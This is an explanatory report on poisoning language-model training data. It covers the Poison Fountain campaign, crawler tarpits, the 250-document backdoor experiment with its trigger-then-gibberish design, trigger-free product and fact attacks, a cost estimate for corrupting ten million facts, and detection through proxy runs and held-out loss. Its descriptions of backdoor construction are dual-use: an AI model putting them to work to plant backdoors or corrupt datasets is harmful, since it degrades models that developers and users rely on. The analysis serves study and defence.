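The clearest evidence against much spreading comes from Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They continued training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on false statements, and trained a second copy on the same text with true statements in their place. One pair of models saw statements about capital cities and another saw statements about the spleen. The changes are in percentage points on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge:

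| Subject of the false statements | Change from the original model | Change from the copy trained on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | −4.4 | −0.3 |
| The spleen | −8.0 | −0.2 |

Nearly all of the apparent damage came from training on a narrow set of repetitive text, whether true or false. Without the second copy, the results would have looked like serious general damage. The 0.3-point difference for capital cities was small enough to be chance.

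Damage did spread slightly beyond the planted facts. Tian and Rizoiu also had eight models play a guessing game. For each country, a program listed eight cities and asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program then picked the city that best fitted the answers. Its rule for picking never changed, so any change in the picks had to come from the model.

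After 1,000 false statements per capital, Google's Gemma 2 9B preferred the false capital in 99% of direct questions. In the game, it picked the false capital only 13% of the time, compared with 3% after training on true statements, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 62%. Most of the new mistakes were therefore other cities. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the best match can be a third city. All eight models lost accuracy, by 3 to 26 points.

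Other findings also suggest that the damage can spread. Kowatek reports that the poisoned medical models made more errors even on medical topics that the false articles hadn't targeted. Churina and colleagues found some loss of commonsense reasoning, although their training text was extreme. In each case, the extra damage seems modest or stays close to the original subject.

An attacker could try to damage a model generally, one subject at a time. If poisoning a subject the size of vaccines takes 0.001% of the tokens, the 0.1% ceiling for comments would cover about a hundred subjects. That would make the model noticeably less trustworthy, though those subjects would still be a small part of what people ask about. The more plausible campaign of 800,000 comments would supply enough text for about one subject, and only if the developer trained on that snapshot alone.

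### Models that repeat bugs

Code is an obvious place to hide errors, since a program can look professional and still fail because of one wrong character. The Poison Fountain project offers broken code to AI crawlers. Public code also contains many accidental bugs. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 17% of the files in The Stack v2, a large open dataset of code, are outdated copies, and that about 17% of the newer versions fix a bug. Roughly 3% of the files would then contain a bug that somebody has already fixed elsewhere.

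Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code leading up to each of 546 known bugs from Java projects and asked them to continue. On average, the models wrote buggy code 149 times and correct code 151 times. GPT-4 was right 12% of the time, compared with 30% on ordinary code. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical one, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

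The study didn't check whether the bugs were in the models' training data, so it doesn't show that the models learned them there. In one example, a programmer had copied a line and forgotten to change "p1" to "p2", and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. A model could make that mistake the way the programmer did, by repeating too much of the line above.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched The Stack v2 for 16,899 one-line bugs and their fixes. In 67% of cases the dataset contained neither version. Where it contained only one, this was more often the fix. In their tests, open models trained on this dataset reproduced buggy lines far more often than fixes, and did so most when the bug had been in the training data. Having the fix there helped only slightly.

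This is better evidence that exposure matters, but it is still a correlation. Bugs that appear in the dataset may differ in other ways from those that don't. For instance, they may come from popular projects whose surrounding code the model has also learned well. By some measures, the models also gave the fix a higher probability regardless of what had been in the training data. To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the bugs.

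*Train in Vain (2026)* comes closer to such a test. Its method, meant for owners of code who don't want others to train on it, adds fragments that don't change what a program does but do change what a model learns from it. When the researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model on the modified code, its ability to write working programs clearly fell once the poison rate reached 10%, and fell further at higher rates. This controlled experiment shows real damage to a general skill. But fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, and an outsider is unlikely to control 10% of the world's public code.

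Incorrect code doesn't always hurt, either. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) compared fine-tuning on 151,251 correct solutions to programming problems with fine-tuning on the same number of incorrect ones, all written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on incorrect solutions scored higher on one test, 52.3 against 47.0. The incorrect solutions covered harder problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness, but it suggests that failed attempts at hard problems can be more useful for training than correct answers to easy ones.

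### Scattered lies or one consistent lie

The experiments leave an attacker with two poor options. If the errors differ from page to page, the model's probability is spread across them, and the correct answer usually remains the most likely. If the same error is repeated, the model can come to prefer it, but only where it is about as common as the truth, and the damage is limited to the subject it covers. Broad errors, such as a false rule of arithmetic, would do the most harm, but they also contradict the largest amount of correct text.

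Obscure facts are easier targets because less text contradicts the false version. Suppose an attacker wanted to corrupt ten million of them, each stated correctly about 20 times in a dataset the size of FineWeb. Matching the correct statements one for one would take 200 million false ones. At 50 tokens each, those would total 10 billion tokens, or 0.07% of the dataset. A chatbot could write them for about $50,000 at the price per token in the medical study.

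If models behaved as in Krestnikov's experiments, they would then prefer the false version about half the time. If a model got half of ten million small facts wrong, many users would eventually notice that it was worse. On these numbers, which are only illustrative, the writing seems affordable and the token rate low. The hard part is getting all 200 million statements into the final dataset. That is 250 times as many as in the hypothetical comment campaign, even before filtering.

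### Weighting sources and checking claims

A developer can change the balance of true and false pages by weighting sources. If a topic has equal numbers of each, using the sites with the true pages three times cuts the false share from 50% to 25%. Nobody has to identify the false pages, but the result depends on how the weights are chosen. Weighting by reputation should favour true pages on most subjects, while weighting by writing quality, which is closer to what Dolma 3's developers do, could repeat false pages that are well written. Neither method helps with an obscure fact that the trusted sites don't mention.

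Comparing claims across pages should catch scattered errors, because they contradict the truth and one another. But the same lie repeated on many sites appears to have independent support. To catch it, the developer needs a trusted reference, such as the medical knowledge graph, and has to know what to look for.

Tian and Rizoiu trained models on real Facebook posts which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. According to the police, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. The trained models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a check that searched for that number would have missed the other eight, including one that said police had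 arrested 13 people.

Later training on the truth can also fix less than it seems to. In one experiment, false capitals had completely replaced the true ones in the training text. After further training on the correct capitals, the models chose the right answer in at least 96% of direct comparisons but scored 11% in the guessing game, slightly below chance. Models without the false training scored 88% in the game after the same correction. The harm was much smaller when false statements had appeared beside true ones, as they would on the web, and those models scored 83% after correction.

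### Running code to find bugs

Code is easier to check than prose because a developer can run it. Running a sorting program can show whether it sorts a list correctly, however professional the code looks. But without tests that specify the right output, running a program shows only that it starts and finishes, and most code on the web consists of fragments without tests.

Developers can have a model write the missing tests, but those contain errors too. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that generated tests rejected some known correct solutions for 134 of the 257 programming problems it checked. It therefore kept a problem only if at least five correct solutions passed the new tests, no more than a quarter of the correct solutions failed, and fewer than 5% of the incorrect ones passed. This filter requires known correct and incorrect solutions for every problem,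 which are available for programming contests but not for ordinary web pages.

Tests would also miss the poison in *Train in Vain*, because the poisoned programs work correctly. A developer would have to look for code that does nothing useful, which ordinary software already contains a good deal of.

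## Poison Fountain and the 250-document result

Poison Fountain is a public campaign that offers broken code and false text to AI crawlers in the hope of damaging the models trained on it. It launched in early January 2026, and its organizers are anonymous. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, an insider told the technology news site The Register that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies, but only the insider's word supports this.

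On their website, the organisers agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The insider called the project a weapon and argued that the technology has spread too widely to be stopped. Poison Fountain is therefore a declared attempt at indiscriminate poisoning, whereas most research on poisoning language models studies how to plant something specific.

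### What the service supplies

The service writes a new page of code or text for every request, and website owners can pass it on to crawlers that visit their own sites. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these pages in August 2026, of which 98% were unique. Three members of the team checked a random sample of 322 by hand:

| Defect | Code (164 pages) | Text (158 pages) |
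|---|---|---|
| At least one defect | 66.5% | 69.6% |
| Broken logic | 56.7% | 62.7% |
| Misuse of a real programming interface | 57.9% | – |
| Made-up fact | – | 41.8% |

One program had two branches swapped, so it recorded "nothing" when it had a value and tried to record the value when it had none. A sports report described a rain-delayed game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist.

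The checkers found no defect in about a third of the pages. Even the defective pages contain much that is correct, such as the grammar of a programming language, so a model can learn something useful from them. The errors also vary, because the service writes each page afresh. In Krestnikov's experiments, varied errors usually left the correct answer as the model's most likely one.

The campaign's Reddit forum opened in February 2026 and had 306 threads by mid-June. The developer started more than half of the threads with a known author and announced 11 new versions of the generator in that time. Claims that the poison works appear in about 40% of the threads, and doubts appear in 16%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of poisoning depends on a few developers, while most participants promote, discuss or question it.

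Poison Fountain is also a small part of the wider resistance to AI. The researchers went through 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 about a concrete action against AI. Only 4.6% of those involved data poisoning. Nightshade, a tool that artists use to make their pictures harmful to image models, came up 465 times, and Poison Fountain came up 64 times.

### Crawler traps

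Several other tools feed generated pages to crawlers, mostly for different reasons:

| Tool | What the crawler receives | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Code and technical text with errors | Damaging models |
| Nepenthes | An endless maze of nonsense pages, sent slowly | Wasting the crawler's time |
| Iocaine | Strings of words, titles and more links | Keeping crawlers away from the real site |
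| Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth | AI-written pages of true but irrelevant facts | Wasting crawlers' time and identifying them |

Nepenthes came out in January 2025 and quickly inspired imitators. The software's maker, identified only as Aaron, says in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* that he was fed up and wanted to fight back "even if it's not successful". Nepenthes generates text by picking each word based on which words tended to follow the previous ones in a sample text. The result makes sense for a few words at a time, as in a passage about "the Red Sox against the Dutch".

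A trap works because every page links to more pages. Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary test site with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the trap, each request turned up 4.37 new addresses on average, so the crawl would have continued until it reached the crawler's own limits. When the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still unvisited.

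AI Labyrinth, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, is the mildest of the four. Cloudflare based the maze's pages on real scientific facts because it didn't want to spread misinformation. Human visitors don't see the links that lead into the maze, so anything that follows several of them is almost certainly a bot. Training on these pages would probably do a model little harm.

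Traps attract a lot of traffic. *Feeding the Crawlers*, a presentation to internet engineers, reports more than 600 million requests for the generated pages of one experimental site. pengfold (2026), who runs a trap as a hobby, received 300,000 to 500,000 requests an hour in March 2026. The server was on course to send 2 terabytes that month, so pengfold began blocking the busiest networks to avoid extra charges.

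Running a trap can therefore burden the operator's own server. In *One in every 2000 IPv4*, the owner of a small server says Iocaine spared the main site many requests. But the crawlers kept returning for more garbage, until generating it overloaded the server's only processor. This account offers little evidence that garbage drives crawlers away.

### A terabyte a day

Poison Fountain's organisers want to serve crawlers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. The target isn't absurd, since fifteen hobby traps as busy as pengfold's would together send out about as much.

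At its target rate, the campaign would serve roughly 7 terabytes of text a week. That is about as much plain text as a Common Crawl snapshot contains, assuming 2.4 billion pages of 500 words each. In a little over a month, the campaign would serve 7.5 trillion tokens, half the size of FineWeb and roughly the amount of pure noise that would raise a large model's loss by a hundredth of a nat.

However, very little of what a website serves ends up in a training set. Many crawlers don't collect training data, and those that do may take only a few pages from each site. Common Crawl is the best place to check because it publishes everything it saves. Zhang and colleagues found 14 pages from Poison Fountain's own feed in its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. Six snapshots of the usual size hold about 14 billion pages, so about one page in a billion came from the feed. To supply 0.1%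 of the pages in a single snapshot, the campaign would need 2.4 million pages, about a million times as many as it got into an average crawl.

The other tools did better, though not by enough to matter. Common Crawl saved 495 different pages from the Nepenthes developer's maze and 55 from a blogger's home-made trap. It also saved 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, most of them apparently generated. Although the Nepenthes maze is endless, Common Crawl took only about 85 copies a month from it, which suggests that its crawler limits what it takes from any one site. If so, serving more pages from the same site achieves nothing, and the campaign would need many cooperating websites.

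Fourteen is a minimum, because site owners who pass on the campaign's poison publish it under other addresses. Each page is new, so researchers can't find it by searching for copies. They found one independent Poison Fountain site that someone had disclosed on Reddit, but Common Crawl had no record of it. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected much more, but the companies don't publish what they fetch.

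Pages also have to get from the crawl into a dataset. Zhang and colleagues searched two 2025 crawls that supplied 443 million FineWeb documents. Common Crawl had saved 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze in those crawls, but they found only one in FineWeb, and it was the only tarpit page they found there. Poison Fountain started too late to appear in that release. Its code would also be hard to get into a dataset, because large code datasets such as The Stack v2 are built from software repositories rather than web pages, and FineWeb discards any page with a curly bracket.

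Nobody appears to have published measurements showing that Poison Fountain has made any model worse. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on its output. The best controlled evidence on harmful code comes from *Train in Vain*, which used fine-tuning with a poison rate of 10%.

### The 250-document experiment

The campaign draws support from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published in October 2025. The paper is the source of the widely repeated claim that 250 documents can poison a language model of any size. The experiment was good, but it tested a backdoor rather than indiscriminate poisoning.

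Alexandra Souly and her colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens, in that order. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack.

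The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

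The team also tested a different backdoor, teaching a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The 250-document result does not show that 250 documents make a model worse in general. The main test compared each model's output after the trigger with the same model's output without it. If the poison had made a model slightly worse at everything, both outputs would have been worse, and the comparison could easily have failed to show it. The researchers also assumed an attacker who wants the model to behave normally until the trigger appears, the reverse of what Poison Fountain's organisers want.

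Poison Fountain's pages don't share a trigger either. They contain assorted mistakes, so training a model on 250 of them doesn't teach it the same thing 250 times.

### What the poisoned models did without the trigger

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* is more useful for judging general harm because Yiming Zhang and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean ones on ordinary requests. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then instruction-tuned the models. In one version, the poison consisted of conversations in which a trigger led to an answer of random characters.

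When the prompt contained the trigger, up to 100% of the answers were gibberish. Without it, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than the clean ones, despite having trained on 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as in the 250-document experiment. The backdoor still worked at a poison rate of 0.001%.

This test is fairly crude. The researchers counted an answer as gibberish only if another model gave it a perplexity above 100, so they could have missed a slight decline in quality. But Hu and colleagues found no visible drop in benchmark scores in their study of backdoored agents, which also used 0.1% poison.

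One of the four attacks in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* needed no trigger. It used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts to train models to favor one product over another or to say, for example, that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The attack could affect any user who asked about one of those pairs, however they worded the question, but it targeted only those pairs.

### Why a trigger needs so few examples

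A trigger works with so few examples because nothing in the clean text contradicts it. Suppose a model learns perfectly how often each continuation follows a given phrase. If the phrase appears n times in clean text and m times in poison, then

poison's share of the prediction = m / (n + m)

The table applies this to 250 poisoned examples of three phrases. The counts for clean text are invented.

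| Phrase | Clean examples | Poison's share | Poison's share with ten times as much clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger that nobody else uses | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A command from an obscure programming library | 1,000 | 20% | 2.4% |
| "She put the kettle on to make a cup of" | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.0025% |

Adding clean text does not weaken the trigger's effect, because none of that text contains the trigger. For the kettle sentence, the model would still expect "tea" almost exactly as before, and a bigger dataset would weaken the poison further. To damage a model in general, an attacker would have to spread a limited supply of poison across a vast number of ordinary phrases and outweigh the clean text that follows each one.

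The formula doesn't explain why 100 documents failed. A real model learns gradually, and it evidently has to train on the trigger a certain number of times before it learns the behaviour. Souly and her colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may help offset the larger amount of clean text they train on between poisoned documents. They tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and a more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish might need more examples.

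General harm depends on the poison rate. In the 250-document experiment, the largest model's training data was 0.00016% poison. Under the power law that Halder and colleagues fitted, the harm at that rate would be 625 times smaller than at 0.1% if the exponent is 1, and about 390,000 times smaller if it is 2.

Poisoning 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training run would take about 9 million documents of the length used in the 250-document experiment, roughly 36,000 times as many as the trigger needed. Even at 0.1%, poisoning did no visible general harm in the smaller models tested.

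### Jokes that fool live search

Some of the best-known "poisoning" stories involve web search, not training. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by how well they eat hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist, with the journalist in first place. Less than a day later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. The story appears on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the chatbots had found the page by searching the web. No company collects a page, trains a model on it and releases the model within a day.

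In another case, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) traces this to joke posts by members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, which is separate from Poison Fountain's. The summary has since been corrected. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

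*AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) gives a third example. In February, Google's AI Overviews described Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath as a cat who wears a top hat, speaks Cantonese and likes sweets.

The hot-dog and cat stories work for much the same reason as a trigger does. Hardly anybody else has written about competitive eating among technology reporters, so a search finds one source and the chatbot relies on it. The rabies story is more worrying because reliable news about an American president is plentiful.

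A joke that stays online may later end up in a crawl and then in a training set. A model trained on it might learn a false claim about one cat, or it might learn that people on a certain forum write absurd things.

### The case for poisoning

Supporters see data poisoning as a form of protest. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026) places it in a tradition of civil disobedience and workplace sabotage that includes hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls and farm workers breaking machinery. On this view, AI companies have taken people's work without asking, and those people have few other ways to respond.

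A more practical argument is deterrence. In *Poison Fountain*, a forum discussion of the campaign, one commenter compares the poison to copy protection, since companies that steal data get poison instead of the real data that paying companies get. Another replies that the campaign's website doesn't support this reading, because it treats AI itself as the threat.

The reply seems right, because a deterrent has to leave its targets a way to comply, and Poison Fountain doesn't. Well-behaved crawlers first request a site's robots.txt, a file that lists the pages they may visit. When Zhang and colleagues requested that file from Poison Fountain's server, it sent generated content instead. A site owner who forbids crawlers from entering a trap gives them a clearer way to comply, since the trap catches only crawlers that ignore the rule. But the Nepenthes developer's own maze had no such rule, so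 Common Crawl saved nearly 500 pages of it.

*Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, an essay by a website owner, suggests that if enough people poisoned their pages, AI companies might have to ask permission before using them. It concedes that making companies behave ethically would take legislation across the world, and perhaps more. The essay proposes ending each blog post with an instruction for a chatbot to obey, so this method too is aimed mainly at models that read the page live.

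Supporters also argue that poison is useful even if it is filtered out, because companies will have to spend more on cleaning their data. But a developer could ignore poison at the scale measured so far, and would need to spend more only if it became common enough to justify new checks. One commenter in the *Poison Fountain* discussion, who wants to slow AI down, argues that each period in which AI is worse than it would have been gives people more time for more serious action. This argument also depends on the poison having a noticeable effect, and there is no evidence that it has.

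Refusing access looks more effective than poisoning. More than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding that over 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4 became fully off limits between 2023 and 2024. A developer who respects those restrictions loses good text from many sites at once, which probably matters more than a few hundred pages of nonsense.

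### The case against

Critics mainly object that the poison won't work and that it will hurt the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* includes both objections. AI companies filter and review their data, so commercial chatbots are hard to poison. More specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies may be easier to damage, because they often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer checks. TechRadar gives no example of this happening, but a small medical dataset would need far less poison than a web crawl.

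The two objections conflict, since poison that every filter catches can't harm anybody's users. Both can be true only if some developers are better protected than others, which is probably the case. The largest companies can run their own crawlers, pay for licensed text and employ people to examine their data. A university group or a small company is more likely to download a public crawl and apply published filters. If Poison Fountain ever grew large enough to matter, these smaller developers would probably be affected first, although the organisers say they are worried about the most powerful systems.

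Poisoning also affects other web users. TechRadar points out that chatbots already struggle with misinformation, and that adding more makes the problem worse. People may come across the false pages too. Wilkowski, who is sympathetic to complaints about AI companies, doubts that such tricks count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text. Poison Fountain and the traps produce machine-made text themselves, and a campaign that met its target would add a terabyte of it every day.

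## Detecting degraded data with held-out loss and small training runs

Developers can test web text for harm by training a model on it. A full-size run costs too much to repeat, so they use proxy runs, which are small, cheap training runs that predict how a dataset will affect a large model. For a new crawl, the check would go roughly like this:

1. Divide the text into batches, such as one per Common Crawl snapshot.
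2. Train a small model on each batch, with the same design, settings and number of tokens.
3. Measure each model's held-out loss on trusted text and its benchmark scores.
4. Repeat the runs for any batch that does badly, then split the batch to find the cause.
5. During the large run, compare the loss with a curve predicted from smaller runs.

Developers mostly use proxy runs to choose good data, not to catch attackers, but a bad enough batch should stand out either way.

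### A pair of models for every crawl

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes a test like this on all 96 of the dataset's snapshots, which the developers ran after noticing that some crawls produced better models than others. For each snapshot, they trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens, and averaged the benchmark scores of the last three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from both runs. Training the 192 models took over 60,000 hours of processing time on high-end AI chips, or about 310 hours each.

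Some crawls scored far worse than others. The team checked whether the most common web addresses had changed and whether benchmark questions had leaked into the text, but found no conclusive explanation. So the method can find a bad crawl without revealing what is wrong with it, and a poisoned crawl with a low score might look like any other poor one.

These scores also vary by chance. Three checkpoints from one run share the same data and starting point, so the six scores give little more information than two independent measurements would. If all 96 crawls were equally good, the lowest-scoring one would still probably be about 2.5 standard errors below the average. In that case, a developer who investigated every crawl more than two standard errors below the average would expect about two false alarms.

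Hugging Face also counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply, yet models trained on the newest crawls were strong. A count like this takes much less compute than a training run. It could reveal a large influx of similar text long before benchmark scores changed, provided that the text contained recognisable phrases.

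Splitting a suspicious batch and training a model on each part can narrow down the cause. When deduplication across all snapshots led to disappointing models, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on data from a single 2013 snapshot, one on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept and the other on text it had removed. The model trained on the kept text was worse, and the researchers confirmed the problem by reading through that text.

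### How often a small run picks the better dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small training runs predict the results of larger ones. They prepared 25 datasets by applying different filters and mixtures to sources such as C4, Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM, and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

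Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these runs used about 2% as much computing power as a billion-parameter run. The 25 datasets make 300 pairs, so this method was wrong on about 60 of them. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better with the same computing power.

Some benchmarks were much more useful than others. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave good predictions with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of the large run. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was hardly better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves. Magnusson and colleagues explain the differences partly by two quantities:

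- **Noise** is how much the score varies between runs that differ only in their seed.
- **Spread** is how much the average score varies between datasets.

A benchmark can distinguish two datasets only if the difference in their scores is larger than the noise. For some datasets, the standard deviation between billion-parameter runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks. The 16 candidate filtering rules that Penedo and colleagues tested for FineWeb all had average scores between 42.03% and 42.93%. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the noise, but some of the ranking may still have been due to chance. To limit this, they trained two models per version of the data and chose benchmarks whose scores varied little between random samples.

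The scoring method also matters. Small models rarely solve programming problems, so counting their correct solutions reveals almost nothing about the data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the models gave to the correct solution, their predictions on two coding benchmarks improved from little better than chance to about 80% correct. Held-out loss also registers small changes in probability before any answer changes.

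The 80% figure is probably too optimistic for detecting poison. The 25 datasets came from different sources or were filtered differently, and none was deliberately poisoned. A dataset and a copy of it with 0.1% poison would be much more alike than C4 and DCLM are.

### How many runs it takes to detect 1% noise

If random noise replaces 1% of the training data, the Chinchilla formula with the corrected constants predicts that the loss will rise by 0.0017 nats in a run of 10 billion tokens, about 15 times the rise at 15 trillion tokens. The original constants give 0.0018 nats and a ratio of about eight. The experiment by Subramanyam and colleagues supports this size of effect, since replacing 5% of the tokens with random ones at 10 billion tokens raised the loss by 0.009 nats, or just under 0.002 per 1% replaced.

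Whether a developer could see such a small rise depends on how much the loss varies between runs that differ only in their random seed. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss across such runs, and δ the rise to be detected. The developer trains n models on clean data and n on the suspect data, then compares the average loss of the two groups. The standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n).

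Suppose the developer wants to detect a real rise 80% of the time and accepts a false alarm 5% of the time when the data is fine. The matching values from the normal distribution are 0.842 and 1.645, so the number of runs needed on each side is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 12.4 × (σ/δ)²

There doesn't seem to be a standard published figure for σ in held-out loss, so the table uses three assumed values. It gives the number of 10-billion-token runs needed on each side:

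| Assumed σ, in nats | 0.1% noise (δ = 0.00017) | 1% noise (δ = 0.0017) | 10% noise (δ = 0.018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 440 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 1,800 | 18 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 11,000 | 110 | 1 |

Detecting 10% noise is easy, and a large company can detect 1% if σ is small. With σ at 0.002, detecting 1% would take 36 runs in total, or about 11,000 chip-hours if each run used as much compute as one of FineWeb's per-crawl runs. The clean runs can be reused as the comparison for every later batch.

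Detecting 0.1% noise, the most poison that comments could contribute, would take hundreds or thousands of training runs. This matters little for random noise, because a rise in loss that is so hard to detect reflects very little harm. It matters more for text whose effect is concentrated in one subject or grows with the size of the run.

Detecting degraded data is harder when a developer has many crawls to check. With a 5% false alarm rate, a developer would wrongly flag about five of 96 clean crawls. Reducing the chance of even one false alarm across all 96 to about 5% would nearly triple the number of runs needed. Running a rough test on every crawl and repeating it only for those that look bad would take less compute.

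### Testing one crawl at a time

Testing each crawl separately makes concentrated poison much easier to find. Suppose that a tenth of one snapshot is noise and that the other 95, all the same size, are clean. Noise then makes up about 0.1% of the whole dataset. The Chinchilla formula gives these rises in loss:

| Training data | Share of noise | Rise in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion tokens from the bad snapshot | 10% | 0.0125 |
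| 27 billion tokens from all 96 snapshots | 0.1% | 0.0001 |
| 15 trillion tokens from all 96 snapshots | 0.1% | 0.00001 |

The rise is about a hundred times larger in the run on the bad snapshot than in the same-sized run on the mixture. Even with σ at 0.005, two models on each side would be enough to detect it at the error rates used above. The FineWeb team trained two models per crawl, so it could have had good reason to suspect a bad crawl if it had compared loss as well as benchmark scores. However, this assumes that clean crawls are all alike, and FineWeb's results suggest they differ.

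If an attack affected every new crawl equally, comparing new crawls with one another wouldn't reveal it. Old snapshots would be a better baseline, since nobody can add text to a crawl that Common Crawl has already saved. But the web also changes for other reasons, so a lower score for newer text wouldn't prove that anyone had attacked it.

Random noise is easier to find by scoring the new text itself with a model the developer already trusts. Such a model might have a loss of about 2 nats on ordinary text and 10.8 on random tokens. If 1% of a batch were random, its average loss would rise by about 0.09 nats, roughly 50 times the rise in held-out loss. Scoring requires no new training run, and the individual scores identify the bad documents. It wouldn't work for fluent false articles, because they are easy for a language model to predict.

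### Following the loss of a large run

A developer can check a very large run by training a series of smaller models, fitting a formula to their losses and extending the curve to the full size. OpenAI used this method to forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code.

Private code makes a good test text because outsiders can't read or alter it. OpenAI keeps its internal code out of training for this purpose, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. Pachocki's November 2026 measurements also use text from OpenAI's codebase. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate losses of 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model.

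These measurements were consistent enough for Cotra, Denain and Cunningham to fit two straight lines to them and date a change of pace to February 2026. A rise of 0.01 nats in loss would have cancelled out about five and a half months of progress at the earlier pace, and a little over three weeks at the later one. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which explains that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

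A chart of loss by release date is a poor way to detect poisoning, because the models on it differ in size, design and data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training compute. That chart would be more useful for detecting poisoning, since a model trained on bad data should have a higher loss than expected for its training compute. Developers presumably have such charts for their own runs.

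The measurements also have to be comparable. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 90 nats. If the passage has 100 tokens, the loss is 0.90 nats per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same passage into 92 tokens, the loss rises to 0.98 nats per token, although the model predicts the passage equally well. A developer can avoid this by keeping the same tokenizer or by measuring loss per character.

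Don't Worry About the Vase also notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The post describes this as doubtful but possible.

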